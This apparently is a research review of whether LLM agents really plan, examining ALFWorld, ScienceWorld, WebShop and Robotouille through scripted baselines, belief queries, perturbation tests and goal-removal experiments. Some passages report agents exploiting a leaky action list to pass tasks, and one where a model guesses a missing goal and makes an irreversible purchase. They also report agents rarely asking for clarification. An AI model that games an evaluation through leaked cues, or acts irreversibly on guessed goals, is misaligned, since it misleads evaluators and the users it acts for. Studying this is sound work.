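| GPT-5-mini | ScienceWorld | 135 | 125 | 91 |

The graph led to the fewest errors in every row. With GPT-5 on ALFWorld, 85.5% of the actions the checker approved were correct when it used the graph, and 77.5% when it used the full record. Xu and Fekri argue that the full record distracts the model with irrelevant text, while a summary can lose important details.

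Summaries also made little difference to success rates. Xu and Fekri tested ABBEL, a method in which the model acts on a written summary of its beliefs, with three models on each of the three benchmarks. ABBEL's success rate was within 1.2 points of ReAct's in all nine comparisons.

### A world model that keeps the belief

A world model predicts what an environment will do. Most world models for language agents are simulators, which predict the result of an action the agent proposes. Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* that this isn't enough when part of the state is hidden. In their example, a car is about to change lanes without knowing what is in its blind spot. A simulator may happen to predict a safe lane change, and the car then hits something. If the driver could ask what is in the blind spot and learn that this is uncertain,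 they would check first.

A program written to test this idea tracks the probability that an object is in each place. In ALFWorld, it starts with equal probabilities for every receptacle where the game can place the object. When the agent searches a place without finding the object, the program sets that place's probability to zero and rescales the rest. The agent can type "query where is egg" to see the remaining places and their probabilities without using a step.

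The study compared four versions of each agent:

- the agent alone
- the agent with WALL-E, a rule-based checker that rejects invalid actions and explains why
- the agent with belief queries
- the agent with both

Kumar and colleagues tested these versions with three models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6) and two prompting methods (ReAct and ReflAct), for 24 combinations of version, model and prompting method in each environment. They used ALFWorld with a limit of 30 steps, 24 of ScienceWorld's 30 task types, and BabyAI, a game in which the agent moves around a grid it can only partly see. They measured the average reward at each point in the step budget, so an agent that finishes early does better than one that finishes late.

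The agents with both aids beat the unaided agents in every case, and they gained more on tasks that were harder for the model. Sonnet was already close to the maximum on ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, so the belief saved it only a few steps there, but it helped substantially on BabyAI, where Sonnet had more room to improve. So what ALFWorld and ScienceWorld hide is no longer much of an obstacle for strong models.

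The benefit could have come from memory alone, since the program also records what the agent has seen. Kumar and colleagues tested a version that keeps this record but has no probabilities. If the agent asks about an egg it hasn't seen, this version replies only that the agent hasn't seen one. With Llama and Qwen, it sometimes beat the unaided agent, but the full version, with probabilities, consistently beat both.

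The belief program uses the game's own rules about which receptacles can hold which objects, which the memory version does not have. The program's advantage may come largely from those rules, and less from the arithmetic of updating beliefs. A version that listed the rules once in the prompt and left the agent to do its own updating would separate the two effects.

One ALFWorld episode shows how much the rules can matter. Sonnet had to heat an egg and put it in the garbage can, in a kitchen with 25 receptacles. Using WALL-E without belief queries, it searched the fridge, countertops, shelves, cabinets, drawers and stove burners, and ran out of steps. With belief queries as well, it learned at the start that the egg could be in only seven places, each with a probability of 0.14. It ruled out the fridge, three countertops and the microwave, then asked again and learned that the garbage can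 and the sink each had a probability of 0.50. It tried the sink, then found the egg in the garbage can, and finished in 20 steps.

WALL-E's checker gave incorrect feedback to put the egg inside the microwave before heating it, and the agent spent six steps following that feedback and undoing the result. Without this error, the agent would have finished in 14 steps.

ScienceWorld hides less than ALFWorld about where objects are. Kumar and colleagues observe that the possible locations of its objects are "far less varied". In their examples, the belief program puts orange juice in the kitchen and flower pots in the greenhouse, both with probability 1. It was uncertain in only one example, where it mistakenly gave six rooms a probability of 0.17 each even though the task stated that the seeds were in the bathroom. The agent ignored these probabilities and went to the bathroom.

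Kumar and colleagues ran ScienceWorld with all the simplifications on, which also makes the locations easier to check. Their ScienceWorld results therefore probably understate how much a belief would help in the full version.

### Good guesses about where things are

The hidden part of these tasks may be easy for any agent with good expectations about where things are. Shridhar and colleagues built ALFWorld partly to find out whether agents could learn such expectations, and BUTLER learned habits like searching all the kitchen drawers for a knife. Today's language models start with far more of this knowledge. GPT-5.1's episodes in the MemPlan tests were too short to include much searching. A fixed script that visits places in order of how often they hold the target object would use the same kind of information.

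One reply is that real homes and shops follow predictable patterns too. People look for milk in the fridge, and experienced shoppers know how sellers tend to word listings. Using such knowledge is a sensible way to act under uncertainty, so a benchmark that rewards it measures something useful.

But this reply only works if the simulation has the same regularities as the real world, and some of ALFWorld's are its own. According to Kumar and colleagues, the game is as likely to put an egg in the garbage can as in the fridge. Common sense can therefore mislead an agent, as it did in the egg task. An agent that trains on thousands of games can also learn the game's placement rules, which are of little use in a real kitchen.

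Kumar and colleagues also tested what happens when the regularities change, by making some of an object's permitted locations much more likely than others. They used a Zipf distribution, in which the probability of the location ranked k is proportional to 1/k^1.25. With seven permitted locations, the most likely would have a probability of about 0.46 and the least likely 0.04. An agent that knew the ranking would need to search 2.4 locations on average, compared with four if all were equally likely.

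The unaided agents did worse under the new distribution, even though the tasks, rooms and permitted locations were the same. Access to the belief restored most of their earlier performance. When the program listed the possible places in random order without probabilities, the agents solved about as many tasks by the end but took longer. So an unaided agent's score on the standard version depends partly on how the game distributes its objects.

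ALFWorld also guarantees that the object is somewhere in the room, so the belief program has no entry for "not here". In a real kitchen, there might be four places where an apple could be and a chance that there is none, each with probability 1/5. If the first three places are empty, the apple is as likely to be missing as to be in the fourth. A person would then have to decide whether to keep looking, go to the shop or ask somebody, which ALFWorld never requires an agent to do.

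## Whether success requires planning

A high score isn't evidence that an agent can plan if a routine that follows a fixed order, without working out what its actions will do, would also score well. Researchers can check this by writing the best routine they can think of and running it on the same tasks. If the routine scores well, the tasks don't require planning.

One script that succeeds without planning is enough to show that success on a benchmark doesn't require planning, whereas a script's failure may only mean that its programmer didn't try hard enough. A successful script doesn't show how other agents solve the tasks. GPT-5.1 may well plan when it plays ALFWorld, but its score isn't evidence of that if a script without planning scores the same.

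Some newer benchmarks come with such scripts. *KiranaBench* (2026), in which language models run a simulated neighbourhood shop, includes four shops run by fixed programs with the same catalogue and random seeds, so readers can judge whether a model's earnings are good or bad. The original papers on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld have no strong script of this kind. WebShop's script buys the first search result, ScienceWorld's random agent picks any valid action, and ALFWorld's expert program can read facts that the game hides from the agent.

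### Patrol, a script that solves ALFWorld

In November 2026 Chen and Chen released LOOKOUT, a set of tests for ALFWorld agents, along with a script called Patrol. A completely fixed list of commands can't work in ALFWorld, because the objects move between games. Patrol gets by with one fact per stop, which is whether the target object is there. It works as follows:

1. Look up how often the target (a bowl, say) lay in each kind of furniture in the training games.
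2. Visit the furniture in that order, opening anything that is closed.
3. At each stop, check for the target, and move on if it isn't there.
4. Once the target turns up, take it and run the remaining commands for that type of task.

For the task "clean some bowl and put it in cabinet" in one unseen room, the Patrol script visits cabinets 6, 5 and 4 and finds a bowl in cabinet 4. It takes the bowl, washes it and puts it away, finishing in ten steps without predicting what any command would do.

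| Program | Seen games solved (140) | Unseen games solved (134) | Average steps, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld's expert | 83.6% | 90.3% | Not reported |
| Patrol, reading observations | 98.6% | 100% | 9.7 |
| Patrol, reading only the action list | 97.1% | 100% | 9.7 |

Patrol beats the expert on both splits. It also solves two more unseen games than GPT-5.1 with ReAct prompting and takes about one step fewer per game.

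When it reads observations, the script fails two games in seen rooms, both because of how the furniture happens to be arranged. In one game, the ladle is on the dining table, which the script visits only after 27 cabinets. In the other, a desk shares a location with the drawer where the script is standing, so the command "go to desk 1" returns "Nothing happens" and the script never looks at the desk.

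### How the action list gives away the answer

The result in the last row of the table is stranger, because that version of Patrol ignores the observations. The admissible-action list contains "take bowl 1 from cabinet 4" only when there is a bowl in cabinet 4 and the agent is standing in front of it, so an agent that has the list can find the bowl without reading what is in the cabinet.

Chen and Chen checked this by adding decoys to the list, so that it offers a "take" command for the target at every receptacle, whether or not the target is there. The list-reading script falls from 100% to 18.7% on unseen games, and to zero on the heating and two-object tasks, where the agent can't make progress until it is holding the object. The observation-reading script still solves every game.

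Text games had a similar problem before language models became the usual agents. Chen and Chen cite a 2021 experiment by Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht in which an agent given valid actions did as well with its observations scrambled into meaningless codes as with the original text.

### What trained agents read

Patrol shows what ALFWorld demands, but the trained agents could still be doing something cleverer. Chen and Chen therefore tested six models on the same games: two untrained Qwen2.5 models and four that other researchers had trained with PPO, GRPO or GiGPO. The tests change complete games in the following ways:

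- **Blanked:** every observation in the prompt is empty, but the action list is correct.
- **Decoy:** the observations are correct, but the list has the fake "take" commands.
- **Both:** the observations are empty and the list has decoys.
- **Silent failure:** each successful "take", "clean", "put" or similar command has a 30% chance of doing nothing.
- **Hint:** the task description names a place where the object is (true) or isn't (false).

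| Test | 7B, untrained | 7B, GiGPO | 1.5B, PPO | 1.5B, GRPO | 1.5B, GiGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 18.7% | 91.8% | 50.7% | 60.5% | 79.1% |
| Blanked | 9.7% | 74.6% | 25.4% | 18.7% | 52.2% |
| Decoy | 19.4% | 83.6% | 42.5% | 49.3% | 61.2% |
| Both | 8.2% | 23.9% | 9.7% | 6.7% | 25.4% |
| Silent failure | 10.4% | 87.3% | 41.8% | 52.2% | 67.2% |
| True hint | 36.6% | 99.3% | 73.9% | 77.6% | 91.8% |
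| False hint | 3.0% | 64.9% | 34.3% | 38.8% | 61.9% |

The 7B GiGPO agent solves three quarters of the unseen games without reading any observations. It still solves 83.6% when the list contains decoys, so it can use either the observations or the list, and its success collapses only when both are bad. The GRPO agent depends much more on observations and loses over two thirds of its success without them, a difference that doesn't show in the two agents' normal success rates.

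Complete games show only the end result, so Chen and Chen also edited single prompts. They took 1,376 situations from the expert's successful games and changed one thing in each, for example by removing the bowl from the observation, from the list, or from both. They then measured the agent's response:

R = σ × [π(A | edited prompt) − π(A | original prompt)]

Here A is the action whose probability the edit should change, π is the probability that the agent chooses it, and σ is +1 if that probability should rise and −1 if it should fall. Suppose an agent takes a visible bowl with probability 0.9, and after the edit removes the bowl, it still tries to take it with probability 0.3. Then R = −1 × (0.3 − 0.9) = 0.6, whereas an agent that ignores the edit scores 0.

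Averaged over the kinds of edit, the 7B GiGPO agent scores 0.50 for changes to the observation and 0.25 for changes to the list. The 1.5B agent has the opposite pattern, with 0.24 and 0.44. So the same training method produced agents that rely on different parts of the prompt when applied to two sizes of the same model.

The 7B agent barely responded when Chen and Chen changed the reply to a successful command to "Nothing happens" (R = 0.03). It carried on as if the command had worked, and it did the same in complete games, where it repeated a silently failed command in only 13 of 403 cases.

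Silent failures also break Patrol. The script never checks whether a command worked, so a single failure loses the game. A cleaning task needs three successful manipulations (take, clean, put), which all work with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 34%. A two-object task needs four, which lowers the probability to 24%. Patrol's actual success rate is 33.6% overall and 17.6% on two-object tasks. If it also repeats any command that gets the reply "Nothing happens", it again solves every unseen game and takes fewer than two extra steps on average.

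Under silent failures, the trained agent scores 87.3% and the simple script 33.6%. The agent usually notices a failure late, when the next command it needs isn't available. For example, it can't wash a bowl that it isn't holding. This adds 7.4 steps per game, but it is still a kind of recovery that nobody programmed.

The false hint lowers the 7B agent's score by 26.9 points. In every unseen game, the agent went first to the place the hint named, so a sentence in the task description overrode whatever search order it had learned.

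### How far ahead an ALFWorld agent has to look

Patrol's author decided in advance that a bowl has to be washed before it goes into the cabinet. An agent without that rule has to work it out. *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this matters using Jev, a model that returns a probability for every option on a list at once, without writing any reasoning. Jev solved 42 of the 134 unseen games (31%).

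Yang and colleagues replayed the expert's successful games and checked what Jev would have done at each step. Jev tends to choose commands that mention something in the task description. It does very well when such a command is right, or when a step directly completes part of the task. It does worse when the obvious command is wrong, and on seen games it got 36% of those steps right. For example, when the task is "put a clean butterknife in drawer" and Jev is holding an unwashed knife, it goes straight to the drawer.

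They then gave Jev the missing prediction. Before each decision, a program tried every available command in a copy of the game and wrote each result next to that command.

| What Jev sees for each command | Unseen games solved |
|---|---|
| The command only | 42 (31%) |
| The command and the game's next reply | 79 (59%) |
| The same, plus the commands that would then become possible | 116 (87%) |

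A simple rule that matched words in the task against the same predictions solved only 18 games, so Jev's judgment contributed to the result. The predictions cover only the next command and what it makes possible. Some steps in ALFWorld require foresight, but most of that foresight is as simple as knowing that going to the sink lets you wash the knife.

The wording of a goal can remove the need to plan. ALFWorld phrases some tasks in two ways: "clean some butterknife and put it in drawer" states the steps in order, while "put a clean butterknife in drawer" describes only the result. At the difficult steps, Jev was right 68% of the time with the first wording and 6% with the second. Yang and colleagues tested only this model, and a model that reasons before it answers would probably do much better with the second wording.

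### Classical planners on the same games

A classical planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions, using an explicit list of what each action requires and changes. It plans in the full sense of the word, but it needs a complete description of the world, which ALFWorld doesn't provide.

LLM-DP, a system from 2023, has a language model guess the missing facts and then plans as though the guesses were true. *MemPlan* reports that LLM-DP solved 96% of the 134 unseen games in an average of 13.2 steps.

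The MemPlan system gives the planner the ALFRED rules in PDDL and represents the missing object by a placeholder. Each place where the object could be gets a cost:

cost of checking a place = 1 + 10 × max(0, 0.5 − r)

The relevance r, between 0 and 1, comes from a text-similarity model that compares the goal with the agent's information about the place. Checking a place has a planning cost of 4 when r = 0.2 and 1 when r = 0.8, so the planner favors trying the more relevant place first. MemPlan carries out only the first action of the plan, reads the result, rules out any place that turned out to be wrong, and plans again. It uses a language model only to turn observations into facts and planned actions into commands.

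MemPlan's average of 6.91 steps per game is close to the minimum. By a rough count, an agent that knew where everything was would need about 5.6 steps on average: four for a simple placing or lamp task, six for a cleaning, heating or cooling task, and eight for a task with two objects. MemPlan therefore spent little more than one step per game on wrong places and closed doors, against about four for Patrol. This is surprising because MemPlan ranks places to search by text similarity, while Patrol has the actual frequencies from the training games.

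Both programs complete 100% of the games, although one plans before every action and the other never does. Their results differ only in the number of steps taken, which the success rate does not measure.

### The same model in a harder kitchen

Robotouille, a cooking benchmark published in 2025, has longer tasks than ALFWorld. In its asynchronous version, actions also take time to have an effect, so an efficient cook cuts the lettuce while the patty is on the stove. The MemPlan study ran the same systems on both benchmarks.

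| System | ALFWorld | Robotouille, synchronous | Robotouille, asynchronous |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, ReAct | 83% | 47.0% | 11.0% |
| GPT-5.1, ReAct | 98.5% | 63.6% | 24.7% |
| LLM-DP | 96% | 57.9% | 18.5% |
| MemPlan | 100% | 71.2% | 41.3% |

GPT-5.1's near-perfect ALFWorld score didn't carry over to Robotouille, another simulated kitchen, let alone to a real one. An inability to plan can't account for all the failures on Robotouille, because MemPlan, which has a real planner and the correct rules of the game, also fails most of the asynchronous tasks. GPT-5.1's failures therefore aren't enough to show that Robotouille requires planning and that GPT-5.1 can't do it.

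The step limit is a likely explanation. ALFWorld agents in this comparison had 150 steps for games that need about six. Robotouille's limit depends on the length of the shortest solution, but MemPlan's planner looks for any plan that works, which may not be the shortest. Li and colleagues set the limit at three times the listed length of each task. In their tests, Qwen3-235B, a large open model, completed 31% of the asynchronous tasks with ReAct. It completed none when it had to write a complete plan at the start and follow it without looking at the kitchen again. With their own method, which organises the model's information as a graph, it completed 72%, or 82% when it could also draw on past experience.

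So systems that get similar scores on ALFWorld do get different scores on Robotouille. But nobody seems to have published a Patrol for Robotouille, and until somebody tries one, its lower scores show only that it is harder, not why.

### Training agents to predict the wrong thing

If planning means working out the effects of actions, an agent that predicts those effects better should plan better. This is the idea behind world-model training, which rewards a model for predicting the next observation closely. Several groups have reported that such training raises ALFWorld scores.

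Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, checked where the gain comes from. They trained three versions of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that differed only in the reward. The first got a reward when its prediction was close to the true next observation, the second when its prediction matched an observation from an unrelated step, and the third on a coin flip.

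| Reward | Correct predictions | ALFWorld success, with action list | ALFWorld success, without list |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.8% | 11.48% | 0.02% |
| True observation | 57.0% | 37.30% | 8.95% |
| Unrelated observation | 27.3% | 34.55% | 14.52% |
| Coin flip | 52.8% | 30.41% | 14.34% |

Training on wrong answers made the model much worse at predicting but tripled its success rate when it had the list. Training on correct answers raised the success rate by less than three points more. Without the list, the model trained on correct answers did worst of the three.

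The trained models all waste fewer steps. With the list, 63% of the untrained model's steps led to no action, because the game or the surrounding program couldn't use its output. After training, 14% to 20% did. The share of steps spent going round in circles fell from about 25% to 2 or 3%. The trained models also compared alternatives more often before choosing. It isn't obvious why a coin flip should teach any of this, but most of the improvement evidently doesn't depend on knowing what actions do.

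The pattern in ScienceWorld is similar but weaker, since every version succeeded in fewer than 2% of attempts. When Che and colleagues gave each agent 64 attempts per task, the untrained model solved 9.5% of the tasks at least once, the model trained on true observations solved 11.5%, and the coin-flip version solved 16%.

There is some evidence on the other side. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How do World Models and Policies Compose in LLM Agents?*, used prediction training as a first stage, followed by ordinary reinforcement learning on task success. Their agent solved 81.8% of unseen ALFWorld games, against 71.9% without the first stage. That is a substantial gain, at a much higher level of performance than in the audit. But the comparison is with no first stage at all, so the ten points could include the kind of improvement that Che and colleagues got from wrong answers. (Another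 form of prediction training, by imitation, lowered the final result to 55.2%.)

Without the action list (the right-hand column of the table), the untrained model's success rate fell from 11.48% to 0.02%, and it solved only three of the 274 games in 64 attempts each. This was mostly because the model didn't know the game's vocabulary, and 98% of its steps produced no action. The drop therefore doesn't prove that the agent had relied on the list for planning. Chen and Chen saw the same problem when they removed the list from their trained agents, none of which then solved any games. The 7B GiGPO agent, for example, typed "go to coffee table 1" when the game required "coffeetable 1". Chen and Chen decided not to use this test to measure perception.

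### Objections to the scripts

Chen and Chen knew that ALFWorld has six kinds of task and wrote out the steps for each in Patrol, so they arguably did the planning and the script only carries it out. But the trained agents can learn the same six sequences from their 3,553 training tasks, and an agent that has learned them no longer needs to work them out.

A language model can also write the rules. In *Kintsugi* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a language model studied failed games and proposed rules for a program that runs without any language model. After three rounds and 13 rules, the program went from solving no ALFWorld games to solving all 134. The first round fixed the 41 placing tasks, the second the 18 lamp tasks and the third the 75 tasks that involve cleaning, heating or cooling. Those numbers exactly match the make-up of the unseen test set, so Cao and colleagues seem to have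 repaired the rules on the same games they used for the final score. Patrol's result is cleaner because its order comes from the training games.

The objection has more force for models that had no training on ALFWorld. GPT-5.1 had to already know that bowls get clean in sinks and apply that knowledge at the right moment, which Jev often failed to do. That deserves some credit, but it is a very short chain of reasoning about familiar objects, and probably closer to remembering how chores are done than to planning something new.

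A different defence is that a learned search order is itself a plan, because a person or a training process worked out the best order once and stored it. An agent that follows a stored plan may be the best kind to have in a stable kitchen, but it can break down when the kitchen changes. Patrol's plan worked perfectly until commands began to fail, and then it lost two thirds of its games. One extra rule repaired it, but only because Chen and Chen knew what had gone wrong. An agent that plans could in principle cope with a change that nobody had anticipated, and people hope a high score indicates that ability.

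The LOOKOUT tests are also unfair to the agents in one respect. In training, the action list was always correct and commands never failed silently, so the agents had good reason to trust the list and move on. Failure on the altered games may show only that an agent hasn't met such conditions before. Chen and Chen acknowledge this and suggest training an agent on the altered games as a control.

Unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation, though. The agents had never seen hints in the task description either, yet true hints helped them immediately, raising the 7B GiGPO agent from 91.8% to 99.3%. The most important result also doesn't depend on the altered games, since Patrol solves the ordinary ones.

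### WebShop and ScienceWorld

The ALFWorld result doesn't transfer directly to WebShop, where the best published program of this kind is much weaker. Cao and colleagues ran a Kintsugi program on 100 shopping requests, again with no language model at test time, and it succeeded on 52%. ReAct succeeded on 32% in the same comparison, and the original WebShop script scored 9.6%. Trained agents do much better, and *TSBPO* (2026) reports 81.1% over 3,000 episodes in the 1,000-product version of the shop. The two studies used different requests and set-ups, so the gap of about 30 points is only a rough guide.

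The order of the steps in WebShop is easy to script, so the gap doesn't show that the benchmark requires planning. *SERO* (2026) uses such a script to help train its agents. The script tries up to three fixed search queries, goes to the right product, selects the options and buys. It can do this only because it is given the target product and the required options in advance. A routine without that information can't tell whether a listing fits the request, as the benchmark's answer-reading oracle also showed. In Yang and colleagues' terms, this is a problem of evaluation, which means judging what is already on the page, and it needs little prediction.

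*Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* describes an agent that changed its behavior without improving its judgment. When a weak model received feedback on its own actions, the share of its episodes with a premature purchase fell from 69.1% to 21.6%. It went back to the search box and kept sending queries instead of comparing products more carefully.

The action list is also less of a problem in WebShop. It names the buttons on the page, and every product has a "Buy" button, so an agent that read only the list would learn nothing about which product to buy.

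No published script seems to cover all of ScienceWorld using only the agent's observations, which a fair test would require. The simulator's expert programs do solve its tasks, and *State-Centric Decision Process* (2026) notes that their solutions can run to more than 40 actions, about four times the length of Patrol's average game.

Such a script would have to handle more than Patrol does. Substances move around and stoves may not work, and in the unsimplified version, which *PACE* (2026) uses, the script would also have to open doors and walk between rooms. It would also have no list that reveals the answer, since the prompts usually give only the formats of commands.

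Many of the tasks still look scriptable, even the ones that Wang and colleagues designed so that recall isn't enough. To test whether unknown substance B conducts electricity, a script could fetch it, wire it into the same circuit every time, look at the bulb and choose a box. It would have to observe only one fact, at the end, just as Patrol observes one fact per stop. Melting and boiling would need a loop that waits and reads the thermometer, and a second source of heat in case the stove is broken. The genetics tasks would probably be the hardest to script, because the agent has to keep two generations of plants alive, control which flowers the bees can reach, and count the colours of the offspring.

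## Whether agents act on the goal they are given

Planning means choosing actions by whether they lead to the goal, so a plan has to change when the goal changes. Suppose an agent in a kitchen is holding a clean bowl. It should go to a cabinet if the task is to put the bowl in a cabinet, and to the countertop if the task is to put it on the countertop. If it goes to the cabinet either way, it isn't acting on the goal, but it will still pass on tasks where the bowl belongs in a cabinet.

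Researchers can test whether an agent acts on its goal by changing or removing the task description, keeping the rest of the prompt the same, and checking whether the next action changes. The timing of the test matters because "go to countertop 1" is a reasonable first step for dozens of chores, so an agent that takes it at the start of an episode regardless of the task may be doing nothing wrong.

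An agent can also pass this test without planning. The Patrol script reads the object's name from the task, so if the task changed from a bowl to a mug, it would look for a mug. Failing the test is more informative, because an agent whose actions don't depend on the goal can't be planning to reach it.

### Replacing the task with "xxxx"

In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu and colleagues took 400 situations from the middle of recorded episodes, 150 each from ALFWorld and ScienceWorld and 100 from WebShop. They replaced every copy of the task description with "xxxx" and kept the earlier actions, the current observation and the available actions. They also removed the agent's earlier reasoning, which might have repeated the task, and left out WebShop episodes with a visible search query.

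The prompt told the model to write out its analysis and then either choose an action or ask the user a question. Each of five models responded ten times to each situation. The table shows how often they acted.

| Model | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 81.3% | 36.7% | 94.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 72.8% | 41.9% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 88.0% | 92.3% | 92.6% |
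| Qwen3-32B | 91.5% | 91.8% | 99.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.5% | 91.6% | 92.1% |

Most of the remaining responses asked for the task, though some were empty or unreadable.

Liu and colleagues then sorted the situations by whether the context suggested a next step. If an agent has picked up a cellphone and walked to a closed safe, the obvious next step is to open the safe. An agent that has only picked up the phone still has to choose where to take it. On a WebShop product page, the obvious next step is to buy once the agent has selected every option, but until then it still has choices to make.

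| | GPT-5.6-Sol, next step suggested | GPT-5.6-Sol, choice open | Qwen3-8B, next step suggested | Qwen3-8B, choice open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 99.7% | 28.9% | 99.5% | 95.4% |
| ScienceWorld | 60.2% | 1.8% | 95.8% | 92.1% |
| WebShop | 100% | 89.2% | 96.4% | 87.8% |

Qwen3-8B acts in nearly every case, whereas GPT-5.6-Sol usually asks when it faces an open choice in ALFWorld or ScienceWorld. In ALFWorld, GPT-5.6-Sol almost never asks when the context suggests what to do, so the overall rate at which it acts there, 81.3%, depends heavily on the sample. Of the 150 situations, 104 suggested a next step and only 35 left a choice open. With equal numbers of each, the rate would have been about 64%.

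### Exploring, guessing and asking

Acting without a goal can still be sensible, since looking in a drawer is useful for many chores and takes one step. To see how often such exploration explained the results, Liu and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.4, judge whether each action depended on the missing details. They report these judgments only for responses that acknowledged that the task was missing. In WebShop, over 99% of the actions in such responses by DeepSeek and the Qwen models depended on the missing details, so exploration can't explain them. In ALFWorld the share ranged from 48% for Qwen3-8B to 90% for DeepSeek, so about half of Qwen3-8B's actions there would have made sense under several goals.

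This analysis is not very informative about GPT-5.6-Sol. The model acknowledged the missing task in only 2.7% of its ALFWorld actions, but its analyses were very short, with a median of 106 characters against DeepSeek's 3,056, so it may have noticed the problem without writing it down.

In one WebShop case, Qwen3.5-Plus noticed that the goal was missing and guessed it. The previous action had selected grey on a page selling curtains, so the model inferred that the user wanted grey ("otherwise why click it?") and clicked "Buy". The guess had some basis, since a competent shopper would probably have clicked grey for a reason. But if the earlier click was a mistake, this reasoning leads to a mistaken purchase, and buying is the one action in WebShop that the agent can't undo.

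Another objection is that the prompts are artificial, because nobody gives an agent the task "xxxx". The prompts also kept their original operating instructions, which in WebShop include a step budget and twelve shopping guidelines, so they still pushed the model to get on with the job. Liu and colleagues therefore also ran complete episodes with more plausible damage to the task:

- In ALFWorld, "put a kettle in the shelf" became "kettle shelf".
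- In ScienceWorld, the task no longer said which colour of box went with which answer, or which way a comparison ran.
- In WebShop, the request asked for two different sizes.

If the agent asked about a missing requirement, it received the full original task. The table gives GPT-5.6-Sol's success rates over 150 episodes per cell.

| | Full task | Damaged task, questions allowed | Damaged task, no questions | Episodes without a question, when allowed |
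|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 94.7% | 90.0% | 94.0% | 100% |
| ScienceWorld | 84.0% | 52.0% | 35.3% | 78.7% |
| WebShop | 36.0% | 31.3% | 31.3% | 100% |

In ALFWorld the agent had no need to ask, because "kettle shelf" still names the object and the destination. ScienceWorld better tests whether the agent will ask, because the agent can't work out the missing rule. If it guessed between two answers, it would be right about half of the time and succeed on about 42% of tasks, not far from the 35.3% it achieved when it couldn't ask. When it could ask, it did so in only about a fifth of episodes. Of the 62 episodes that succeeded with the full task and failed with the damaged one, 59 contained no question.

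GPT-5.6-Sol and DeepSeek requested the task in more than half of their "xxxx" responses in ScienceWorld. This suggests models can notice a missing goal but usually don't act on it. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, found the same gap in question answering. Models often recognised that a question was ambiguous when asked to judge it, but otherwise overwhelmingly answered it directly. Giving them relevant documents made them even less likely to ask, much as a suggestive context did in ALFWorld.

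Better prompts can help agents seek clarification when a request is incomplete. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, removed details from half of the tasks in versions of ALFWorld and WebShop. At every step, the model was prompted to rate its confidence in its action and, separately, how incomplete the request seemed. If the incompleteness rating reached a threshold, the surrounding program asked for clarification. Matsnev scored the questions with F1, which rewards asking about incomplete requests and penalises asking about complete ones. Averaged over five models, including GPT-5.1, the F1 score on ALFWorld was 73% higher than with a prompt that asked for a single confidence rating.

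Language models can also follow goals reliably in a simple enough setting. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, walk to a goal square on a grid it could see in full. Swapping the start and goal squares did not significantly change its performance. But when the grid contained a useless key, the agent picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. Chen and Chen's false hints similarly drew ALFWorld agents to the wrong furniture. So these agents use the text of the task, but nearby things that look like part of a task can also influence them.

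### Why the environments differ

The three environments gave different results partly because Liu and colleagues sampled different kinds of situation. Every WebShop situation placed the agent on a product page, two steps into the history, with the "Buy" button available. The agent was one click from finishing and couldn't see the search query that would have shown what the user wanted. The WebShop figures therefore don't measure how an agent would behave with an empty search box and no request.

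ScienceWorld has a built-in command, "task", that reprints the task description. Liu and colleagues counted it as a request for information, and it may have made asking seem like a normal move. ScienceWorld's 30 tasks also use different equipment and procedures, so an agent holding a battery in the workshop has many possible next steps. ALFWorld's tasks are much more alike, so an agent holding an object at a receptacle can make a good guess at the next command without knowing the task. These explanations are plausible, but nobody has tested them separately.

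Damaging the task description also has the largest effect in ScienceWorld, where the lost detail often determines the answer. The WebShop results are harder to interpret because GPT-5.6-Sol succeeded on only 36% of requests even with the full description.

### What fine-tuning does to the goal

Liu and colleagues suspected that training makes the problem worse. If a recorded shopping episode ends with a purchase, a model can learn to predict that purchase by comparing the product with the request, or from the pattern that people tend to click "Buy" after selecting the last option. Imitation learning rewards both equally, because it only scores the probability the model gives to the recorded action.

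To look for this, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned seven open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on recorded episodes for 800 steps and measured their attention during training. Attention is the set of weights that determines how much a model draws on each earlier word as it writes the next one. Overall, attention to the task description fell during training, and attention to the current observation rose. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because a model can copy task information into later parts of its processing and read it from there. Liu and colleagues point this out, and they ran a second experiment on what the models did.

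They built 458 pairs of tasks for this. In each pair, the situation stays the same but a new task makes the recorded action wrong. For example, if the recorded action selected blue, the new request might ask for red. They checked in the simulator that the new task was possible, then counted how often the model produced the old action anyway.

| Model | ALFWorld, before and after training | ScienceWorld, before and after | WebShop, before and after |
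|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.6% → 14.3% | 0.6% → 6.6% | 7.4% → 12.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.6% → 42.9% | 0.0% → 16.3% | 0.1% → 19.5% |
| Ministral-8B | 6.0% → 55.0% | 2.2% → 33.1% | 4.9% → 22.9% |

The old action became more common in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and environment. The exception was Qwen3-4B in WebShop, where its rate fell from 10.0% to 8.6%. Reinforcement learning also made the old action more common for Qwen3-4B, including in WebShop, where the rate rose from 10.0% to 34.8%.

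The "before" figures probably make the untrained models look better than they were, because a response without a readable action counts as not repeating the old one. But the repetition rate also rose in nearly all cases between training steps 20 and 800, after the models had probably learned the format.

Even after Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on all three environments together, it repeated the old ALFWorld action only 7.2% of the time. It gave their verified next step for the new task 13.3% of the time. The rest of its responses did something else, which may or may not have been useful. Liu and colleagues also never told the agent that the task had changed, so its history showed progress towards a goal it no longer had.

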